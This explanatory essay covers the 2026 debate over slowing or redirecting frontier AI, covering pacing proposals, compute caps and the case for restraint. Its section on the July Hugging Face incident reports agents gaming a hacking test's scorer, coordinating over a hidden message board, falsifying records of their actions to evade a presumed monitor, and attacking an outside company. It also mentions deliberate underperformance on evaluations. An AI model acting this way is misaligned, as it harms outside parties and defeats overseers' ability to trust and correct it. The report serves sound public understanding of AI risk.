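# Whether to restrain AI capabilities or redirect them toward human benefit, and who should decide

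## The choice between limiting AI and steering it

Artificial intelligence (AI) has grown powerful quickly, and the people who build it, govern it and live with it disagree about what to do next. Some favour restraint, which means deliberately limiting how capable AI becomes or how fast. Others favour redirection, which means keeping AI's power but changing what companies build it for, so that more of it goes to medicine, science and ordinary needs. Both camps also have to say who should decide, because a few companies now make most of the decisions. The arguments are decades old, but in the second half of 2026 they became an open dispute among AI companies and governments.

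In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked the whole industry to slow, but not halt, the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, replied on 15 September without naming anyone. He argued that every company already has the responsibility and the incentive to move only as fast as it safely can, and that spending most of its computing power on serving people is one of the best ways to develop the technology safely (Associated Press, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, ABC News, 2026). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, then took up Zuckerberg's idea in the conservative outlet Townhall, arguing that companies should cure cancer instead of racing to build AI that improves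 itself.

Both chief executives have money at stake. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without losing commercial advantage. Zuckerberg was recommending that his rivals make a commitment that, by his account, Meta had already made.

### Three questions in one dispute

The question that Amodei, Zuckerberg and Thayer all seem to be answering is actually three questions: how capable AI should become and how fast, what people should use it for, and who may decide the first two. Answering one leaves the others open.

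Even if everyone agreed to stop making AI more capable tomorrow, people could still use the existing models for drug discovery, advertising or break-ins. Amodei said at a conference that under such a freeze companies would be using perhaps 5 or 10 percent of the technology's possible value, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*. His figure is a guess by someone who sells the technology, but the existing models would have these uses even if it is wrong.

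People who agree on what AI should be used for can also disagree about how fast to develop it. Amodei and Thayer both want AI to cure disease. Amodei, whose father died of an illness that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he still wants capabilities to grow more slowly. Thayer is relieved that Washington has avoided "a complete stalling" of development. Whether the cures require more capable systems than today's, or only more computing time on existing ones, is a factual question that agreement on the goal doesn't answer.

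*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, collects statements from AI company employees who had signed a July letter about slowing down. One of them, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, agreed with his employer's stated view that democratic processes, not individual labs, should set the pace of progress. So a person can want the option of slower progress and still object to a company making that decision. Companies that set their own pace can also choose to slow down. Zuckerberg would leave the pace to each company, and Meta used that freedom to hold back its Muse agent for several months over safety. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, would also leave it to the companies, and he advises them to fix unsafe products and otherwise "run as fast as they can."

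The questions of whether to limit AI and how to steer it overlap in places. Preventing a capability from being built also prevents its use. Zuckerberg and Thayer both claim that devoting computing power to users also slows the race toward self-improving AI. If so, a decision about how to use AI would also address how fast it develops. They may be right, but this is a claim about how companies would behave, and it needs evidence.

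### The basic terms

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, plus a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training sets the numbers. The developer starts with random ones, runs the model on enormous amounts of text and other data, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to shrink the error. This goes on for weeks or months, and later rounds reward the model for completing tasks. Inference is running the finished model to produce an output, without changing the numbers. The model often runs as an agent, taking many steps on its own, such as searching the web or running code, to finish a job.

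Compute is the computing power that either process uses, in practice supplied by specialised chips in data centres. Many chips can do both jobs, so a company can shift compute from building its next model to serving the users of its current one. Thayer cites an estimate that leading developers spend less than 40 percent of their compute on inference, and he treats the rest as part of the race toward self-improvement, though it also includes training ordinary products. Inference, in turn, includes running AI agents that do research inside a company, so a high share of inference doesn't show that the public benefits.

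A capability is anything an AI system can do, whether or not anyone allows it or asks for it. A model that could write a computer virus but refuses to still has that capability. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so which models qualify changes every few months.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. It differs from capability, since a system can be very good at pursuing the wrong thing. In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies without being asked to. Amodei worries that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could do far more damage. Business Standard's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* quotes Zuckerberg calling trust and alignment the most important "capabilities" for telling models apart, which blurs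 the distinction between alignment and capability. He is still right that customers won't want agents that ignore them, but customers can only punish the failures they notice.

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which can then do better research, and so on. People use the phrase for different degrees of this. Amodei uses it to cover AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, which is already under way. Thayer means AI systems building their successors with no human involved. Someone could think that what Amodei describes has begun but what Thayer describes hasn't.

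Superintelligence has the most confusing history of these words. Researchers use it for AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The order gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" has in federal law and does not change the statutes, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026). In late November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would make the term mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026). Thayer, who writes SI for AI throughout, mentions a September poll in which a majority favoured an immediate halt to superintelligence development. Such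 a halt would apply only to systems not yet built if the word has the researchers' meaning, but would include chatbots and spam filters if it has the government's.

Frontier models in December 2026 are not superintelligent by the researchers' definition, but they are far more capable than the chatbots of a few years ago. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI had gone in four years from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Unreleased systems from OpenAI and Anthropic have since resolved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, including the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. When Thayer wrote, AI had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and in November mathematicians had a proof, found with AI. Agents can also break into well-defended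 computer systems without being told to. Medicine has advanced less, and Thayer asks pointedly which diseases AI has cured since Amodei wrote in 2024 that people were underestimating its benefits. One side of the debate therefore considers the speed of progress dangerous, while the other thinks a great deal of AI's power is going to the wrong things.

### Older roots

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) made a well-known early case for holding back. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and intelligent robots. He reasoned that these, unlike bombs, could copy themselves, and that small groups could make them with knowledge alone. He rejected building defences because he thought a strong enough shield would be as dangerous as the threat. Instead he proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development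 of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the US decision to abandon biological weapons, which were hard to create but would have been easy for others to copy afterwards. Joy recognised that relinquishment would be harder to verify for the new technologies, because they had large commercial markets and inspectors would have to tell banned work from legitimate work. He expected this to require inspection on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets. Within weeks, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) dismissed relinquishment as unrealistic. Joy was asking for more than Amodei does now, since pacing does not require giving up any field of knowledge.

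The tradition of steering computers toward human needs is older still. In 1957 the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on preparation, such as looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He admitted that this was a sample of one, but it led him to propose in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that people should set the goals and judge the results while machines did the routine work in between. He conceded that machines might one day do most of the thinking, and guessed that the partnership could last 10 years or 500. In Prospect's *AI's biggest secret* (2025) the economist Daron Acemoglu credits this line of thought with the computer mouse, the hyperlink and the internet, and argues that companies chasing human-level machines are neglecting it to serve their own interests rather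 than society's. He also doubted that anyone could easily get deep expertise from a general-purpose AI. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 have made that doubt outdated, but his argument that companies are choosing a direction, and could choose another, doesn't depend on it.

### From July to December 2026

Until the summer of 2026 most calls to limit AI came from outside the leading companies. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published an open letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatures. On 28 July 2026, after that month's Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, but did not yet ask anyone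 to slow down. By one count that used LinkedIn for the staff totals, the signatories made up roughly 10 percent of the workforce at Anthropic, 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google, but they included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

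In August, Zuckerberg published an essay arguing that AI's power should be spread widely rather than held by a few companies or governments. In September, Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Amodei's essay followed within days, and Altman and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI backed it before Zuckerberg responded. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including Amodei, Zuckerberg and Huang, signed a safety accord that has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

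*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites one exit poll from the 3 November elections in which 56 percent said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The poll asked about AI and data centres together, so the result doesn't separate voters worried about runaway AI from those worried about their electricity bills. Democrats won both chambers and take over in January 2027, with Trump still in the White House, but they have yet to agree on who should handle AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that by 1 December some incoming House committee leaders were reportedly lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

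## What it means to restrain AI capabilities

Slowing AI down could mean banning the development of superintelligence, pausing large training runs for six months, or waiting longer before selling a finished model. These proposals differ in what companies would have to stop doing and what would let them start again. They would mostly leave existing AI systems in place.

### From a ban to a delayed release

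A permanent ban forbids a kind of AI regardless of what anyone learns about it later. Joy's relinquishment came close to this. The main proposals since 2023 don't go that far, including the one people most often call a ban.

A conditional prohibition forbids something until stated conditions hold. In the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, the signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project also had "strong public buy-in". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "superintelligence" in roughly the researchers' sense, not the government's. The statement doesn't specify how to measure consensus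 or buy-in, or who would judge whether the conditions had been met.

Signatories disagree about whether the statement calls for a ban. The AI researcher Stuart Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Russell is right about the wording, but the prohibition would never end if scientists never agreed that superintelligence is safe. Until they did agree, a developer would find it hard to tell the prohibition from a ban.

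A pause stops work for a limited time. The best-known request for one is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with 31,810 signatures. It called on all AI labs to stop immediately, for "at least 6 months", the training of "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", which was then OpenAI's newest model. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The letter did not call for a halt to AI development in general, and it asked researchers to make existing systems more accurate, safe and trustworthy. It gave no test for "more powerful", so a lab training a model of about GPT-4's size might not have known whether the pause applied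 to it.

A single company can pause on its own. According to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that its new model Astra was extremely good at hacking. The company used the time to tighten security and run more tests. At the other extreme, under "AI 2040: Plan A", a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China would pause together for a couple of years, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*.

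A cap sets an upper limit on either the compute used to train a model or the capability of the model that results. A regulator can calculate the compute in advance, because a developer has to plan a training run around it. Capability is closer to what people worry about, but nobody can measure it until the model exists, or at least until training is well under way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cap on compute. Its draft treaty, presented as a practical version of the October 2025 statement, would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10^24 FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The treaty might last for decades, and its drafters concede that it would forgo some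 beneficial AI.

Pacing slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, defines it as controlling when AI above a specified capability level gets built in a given jurisdiction. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes three methods: input limits, which reduce the resources that go into improving AI; safety gates, which require a model to meet a standard before work continues; and speed limits, which cap progress over a given period. Under a pacing proposal from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, the government would identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would push it to shift computing power and staff to other work, such as building applications. Leicht complains that "no one knows what that means",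 and the line between pacing and a pause is unclear. The AI Futures Project lists a temporary pause as the first of its four options for pacing, while Amodei insists that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

The AI Futures Project's second option shows how an input limit might work. Companies would have to spend at least 70 percent of their compute running models for outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research whose results they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for making AI more capable. The publication requirement is meant to stop companies from disguising capability research as safety research, since they would have to share the research they paid for with their competitors.

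Withholding comes last in the process, when a company has built a model but keeps it, or some of its abilities, from the public. The company can still use what it has built. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* doesn't count release delays as pacing, because they don't slow the growth of capabilities. Scripps News reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models.

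Unlike all of these, limits on generality or autonomy restrict the range of what a system can do rather than its peak ability. A model might be better than any chemist at predicting how a drug binds to a protein, yet be unable to write software or send an email. The signatories whom Hardin quotes often want this. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, asks for powerful tools that help cure diseases but not for "autonomous smarter-than-human machines". Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes a more precise version, in which an international project would have a monopoly only on very large training runs aimed at automating AI research or chip design, or at other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still do other large runs, though someone would have to judge what each run was really for.

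Autonomy is easier to limit after training than generality is, since a company can deny a model internet access or require a person to approve its actions. But a capable enough model may get around these limits. The Decoder reports in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face in July 2026 by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in an intermediary server and working their way to a machine with internet access.

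### What the July 2026 letter asks for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by employees of AI companies, asks the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development. The companies believe they might be close to automating AI research, which the paper warns could make capabilities grow faster than anyone can understand or control. It argues that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no tools for slowing everyone together.

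The letter's signatories asked for a way to slow automated AI development, not AI in general, and did not ask anyone to use it yet. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, thinks this wording is why so many people could sign, and complains that opponents ignored the distinction from the start. OpenAI's endorsement kept the distinction, placing the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

The signatories agreed on the request but disagreed about whether and how to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and wants countries and companies to coordinate on slowing it. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, doesn't know whether slowing down will ever be necessary but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, and that he signed because he prefers a planned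 approach to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam hopes the governance tools won't become sprawling. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wants companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. According to Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, Boaz Barak, also of OpenAI, believes that staying in control of AI would require a cap on the rate of progress but knows of no good way to set one. The 1,200 signatures are therefore good evidence that people inside these companies want the option of slowing down, but much weaker evidence that they want to slow down now.

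### Amodei's two proposals

Amodei signed the July letter and went further in a September essay, which proposes three steps that he says needn't happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, the means to check its safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Only the first step committed Anthropic to anything immediately, and because that step concerns verification, the essay did not by itself slow AI development.

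On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, both summarise them:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or begin using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
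2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test and audit models. Regulators could block a release, and also internal training or use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, the kind with no human intervention or understanding.
5. The government would pace the frontier by blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei prefers this to compute caps, but he proposes no values for the thresholds.

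The speed limit is the most specific of these. A company that trains a better model can immediately use it to write code and run experiments for the next one. Amodei would make the company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a model with significantly greater capabilities to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the wait. In the meantime, the company could still use the model for safety work, and human researchers and older models would continue to make progress. A 90-day wait would have little effect on a company that needs a year to produce each model, but a large one if AI had cut that time to a month. The effect would also depend on how "significantly greater" is defined, because a company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps.

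In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect of the wait Amodei proposes. If the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, however small, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These figures are the middles of very wide ranges, and Lifland's group wants much stronger restraint than Amodei does, so it has some reason to find the proposal too weak. Still, a small effect seems plausible for a rule that lets most research continue.

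Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Under Lifland's model, keeping to the 14-day wait throughout would cause delays of about two and four weeks. The six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continues, though that figure is probably a slight underestimate. ABC News reported in its headline that Anthropic was delaying training "over safety concerns", but Amodei says no incident prompted the decision.

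Amodei still rejects a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal. Mowshowitz has asked whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that bound every country. Such a pause would remove his concern about authoritarian states but not his other two reasons, and Amodei hasn't said whether those would be enough for him to oppose it.

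### How much a compute cap allows

Amodei's preference for capability thresholds over compute caps makes more sense with some arithmetic. Researchers use "effective compute" to describe how much training a model has really had, allowing for improvements in method:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers find ways to reach the same performance with less computing. For illustration, suppose it triples every year and a government caps training runs at today's size. After one year, a run at the cap would achieve what would have taken three times the compute at the start, and after two years, nine times. To hold this effective compute constant, the government would have to cut the cap to a third of its size every year.

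A fixed compute cap is closer to pacing than to a freeze, because effective compute still grows as efficiency improves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in compute for the largest training runs at about five times a year. If efficiency also triples each year, effective compute would grow about 15-fold a year without a cap, or 225-fold in two years. With a cap, it would grow 9-fold in two years.

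A tripling is near the low end of the published estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrives at about three times a year, based on the falling price of running models. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* finds that the compute needed for a given performance halves roughly every eight months, or a gain of 2.8 times a year. The newest paper to give a figure, *From AGI to ASI* (2026), cites a 2025 estimate of about six times. At that rate, a fixed cap would permit 36 times the effective compute after two years, and the government would have to cut the cap sixfold each year to keep up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives about nine times a year for the models with the best algorithms, with estimates from 3 to 40. The highest figure is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),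 where Scher and colleagues also wrote their treaty. The figure measures how quickly the cost of matching an existing capability falls, and it relies partly on subjective weights.

These numbers are too uncertain for any one of them to be the basis of a legal limit. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten, and that much of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Progress is also uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to one design change, from older LSTM networks to the transformers that modern models use. A cap that shrank by the same proportion every year would be too strict in most years and far too loose after a breakthrough like that. The same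 paper finds much smaller gains at very small scales, perhaps only twentyfold in a decade, so a low enough cap might also slow the improvements that undermine it.

Scher and colleagues allow for this problem. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, then after about a year and a half a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP would match one of 5 × 10^24 FLOP today, roughly what OpenAI used for its open model gpt-oss-120B. Their treaty therefore restricts research into better algorithms as well as the size of training runs. Inspectors would find it much harder to detect a new algorithm than to count chips.

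### Three hard cases

A rule about releases would not cover a model that a company uses only internally, even though that model may be designing its successor. The pause that the 2023 signatories wanted would have covered it, because they asked labs to stop training. Amodei's second principle would also cover it, because it lets regulators block internal use. His waiting period would not stop the company from selling the model to the public on the first day, as long as its own researchers didn't use the model to improve the next one. The AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage of its own stricter version, in which companies could do AI research only with models at least nine months old. The public would then usually get a new model before the company's research teams did, which is the reverse of what happens now.

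A second company trains a model that can break into computer systems, then adds safeguards so that it refuses to. The capability is still there, so this is withholding, and it lasts only as long as the safeguards do. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was testing models on a hacking benchmark, and at least one of them had "reduced refusals" because the company had relaxed the safeguards to see what the model could do. Anyone enforcing a capability cap would have to test models in the same way, whereas someone enforcing a rule about releases could reasonably test the version that customers get. The tester also has to watch for companies that deliberately train their models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving the model extra training on the task and seeing whether the missing ability appears.

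In the last case, a company takes a model from last year and lets it work on a problem for a day instead of a minute, or runs thousands of copies together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes techniques for using more compute at this stage that can make a finished model considerably better. If capability means what a system can do, the system has become more capable without further training. A cap on training compute doesn't limit this, and a rule that moves chips from training to customers, like the 70 percent minimum, makes more compute available for it. A capability cap would apply, but only if the testers ran the model for as long as its richest user could afford to. The draft treaty would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside monitored facilities. Inside those facilities, companies could keep running existing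 models, and inspectors couldn't tell from the treaty's training limits how capable a very large number of copies had become.

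## The argument for restraint, step by step

People who want to slow AI down rarely lay out their whole argument, but most versions of it rest on five premises:

1. More capable AI could cause severe or irreversible harm.
2. Knowledge of how to make AI safe is falling behind what AI can do.
3. Extra time can be turned into safety.
4. The cost of waiting is acceptable.
5. Others will hold back too.

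Someone can accept the first three premises and still oppose restraint, because delay might postpone too many cures or a rival might not wait. The last two need separate treatment because they depend on economics and how companies and countries behave. The first three are mostly about the technology, and the second half of 2026 produced a good deal of evidence on them.

### What happened at Hugging Face

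The most detailed evidence for the first premise comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reviewing the agents' messages and written reasoning.

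On 8 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a string of data that proved it had got in. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on those started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software from the same server, and they found they could leave messages there by creating folders. Roughly 1,200 agents used this message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days.

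Within hours the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. They held back from submitting it because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained a flag the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, but the agents put enormous effort into fooling it. One coordinated the work and sent out hundreds of assignments. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task but might teach the group something. At least 96 agents falsified part of the record of their own actions, though METR saw only small trials of this.

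The attack grew out of the same project. An agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the group looked for records of other ExploitGym runs that might show how the scorer worked. On 11 July one agent discovered that a malicious dataset could make Hugging Face's servers return unrelated data, and another then ran its own code on them. About 700 agents joined in. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90 percent took part, although their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer rather than steal answers.

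The agents broke into another company because they were trying to pass a test, not to seize power or hurt anyone. This is arguably more worrying than malice would be, because companies give their agents tests and targets all the time. But METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have gone on to do something worse. The investigators also couldn't run the main model involved, and they had so much text to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable". One investigator, giving a personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

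Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one in this incident, no better aligned but more capable, could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one controller) and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This would require agents to keep getting better at hacking while neither their alignment nor the world's defences improved fast enough to compensate. The first condition is very likely to hold. The other two are harder to judge, since OpenAI has tightened its security since July and defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. Amodei presents his 6 to 12 months as a worry and doesn't show how he arrived at it. A botnet of that size would do severe harm, but probably not irreversible harm. His argument that it could lead to permanent loss of control relies on a further claim,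 that the damage would keep growing as AI became more powerful.

### Normal technology and the extinction thesis

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that harm on this scale will come so quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. The word "normal" is slightly misleading. They explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they don't mean mundane or predictable.

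Their argument is about what happens after a capability exists. In July 2026, Narayanan said that so many bottlenecks lie between a capability and its effects, "both good and bad", that the effects will take decades (Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*). AI as Normal Technology's *At a glance*, the pair's guide to their essays, summarizes one of them as claiming that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. They have not retreated from this view since the summer's events. When Narayanan appeared on Ezra Klein's podcast in October, Klein introduced the view as the idea that AI is close enough to past revolutionary technologies for people to have a road map (*Intelligence Isn't Power*, 2026).

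The bottlenecks are real when an effect depends on institutions changing. A hospital that wants to use an AI system has to test it, buy it, train its staff and work out who is liable. But Hugging Face did not have to adopt anything for the agents to break in. An attack can skip most of the steps that slow down a useful product, so the theory is better at predicting when AI will transform medicine than when it will cause a disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the July attack began with exposed credentials, an old problem with well-known remedies. If ordinary security can contain AI agents, it deserves more effort than slowing AI down. Their underlying disagreement with Amodei is about whether it can contain agents that are much better at hacking.

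Ben Goertzel, who was already trying to build human-level AI in 2000, disputes the most extreme version of the first premise. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), he calls the thesis that superintelligence would kill everyone "extremely incorrect". He grants that the risks are real and that the industry isn't taking adequate care, but accuses people like Amodei of mixing sincere worry with self-interest. In an earlier reply to the thesis, he accepts that nobody can be certain AI won't cause extinction but calls the leap from uncertainty to "everybody dies" a failure of imagination. Clark (2025) reposted part of that reply with approval in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*.

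Uncertainty doesn't justify confidence in the worst outcome, as Goertzel rightly says, or in a good one. The first premise only requires that severe or irreversible harm be possible. Goertzel has a self-interest too, since he has spent decades trying to build AGI. His concessions put him closer to Amodei than the tone of his essay suggests.

### Whether safety is falling behind

The second premise compares two speeds, and the companies have published much more about one of them than the other. In September OpenAI reported that its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour in its research organisation, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In June the agents had still been doing less than the humans. Effort is an odd thing to measure, because an agent can spend a day going nowhere. In November,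 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave estimates of how often agents finish research tasks on their own:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The results varied widely by task. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them and 25 percent at writing the code that serves finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that work that looks finished can still contain mistakes that take people considerable time to correct. OpenAI sells coding agents, so it has a reason to make them look productive, but it published the poor results along with the good ones. Its researchers also seem to value the agents. The median researcher said they would give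 up 30 percent of their team's compute to keep the agents for three months.

Finishing half the tasks doesn't make research twice as fast. A simple formula shows why, if agents do their share of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of the work that people still do)

If agents did 46 percent of the work, people would still do 54 percent, and research would go about 1.9 times as fast. At 90 percent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times. A company could automate half its research without outsiders noticing much, and then become much faster as agents learned the last few kinds of task. In practice the gains would be smaller, because agents take time, people have to check the agents' work, and experiments need compute. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as the other bottlenecks ease.

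The tasks that remain may be the hardest to automate. In August, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* described a test by Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues, who gave agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The researchers who wrote the papers reviewed the agents' results and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions, but dropped them on the basis of poor or artificial data and never really changed course afterwards. When they were criticized, they added caveats instead of fixing the problem. Both runs ended with more than half the budget for AI use unspent. The test covered only two papers, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and it came before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It is still a good reason not to treat the November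 figures as proof that AI research will soon be fully automated.

OpenAI is also uneasy about the speed and says it doesn't know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called on companies to slow down voluntarily and wants mandatory safety rules.

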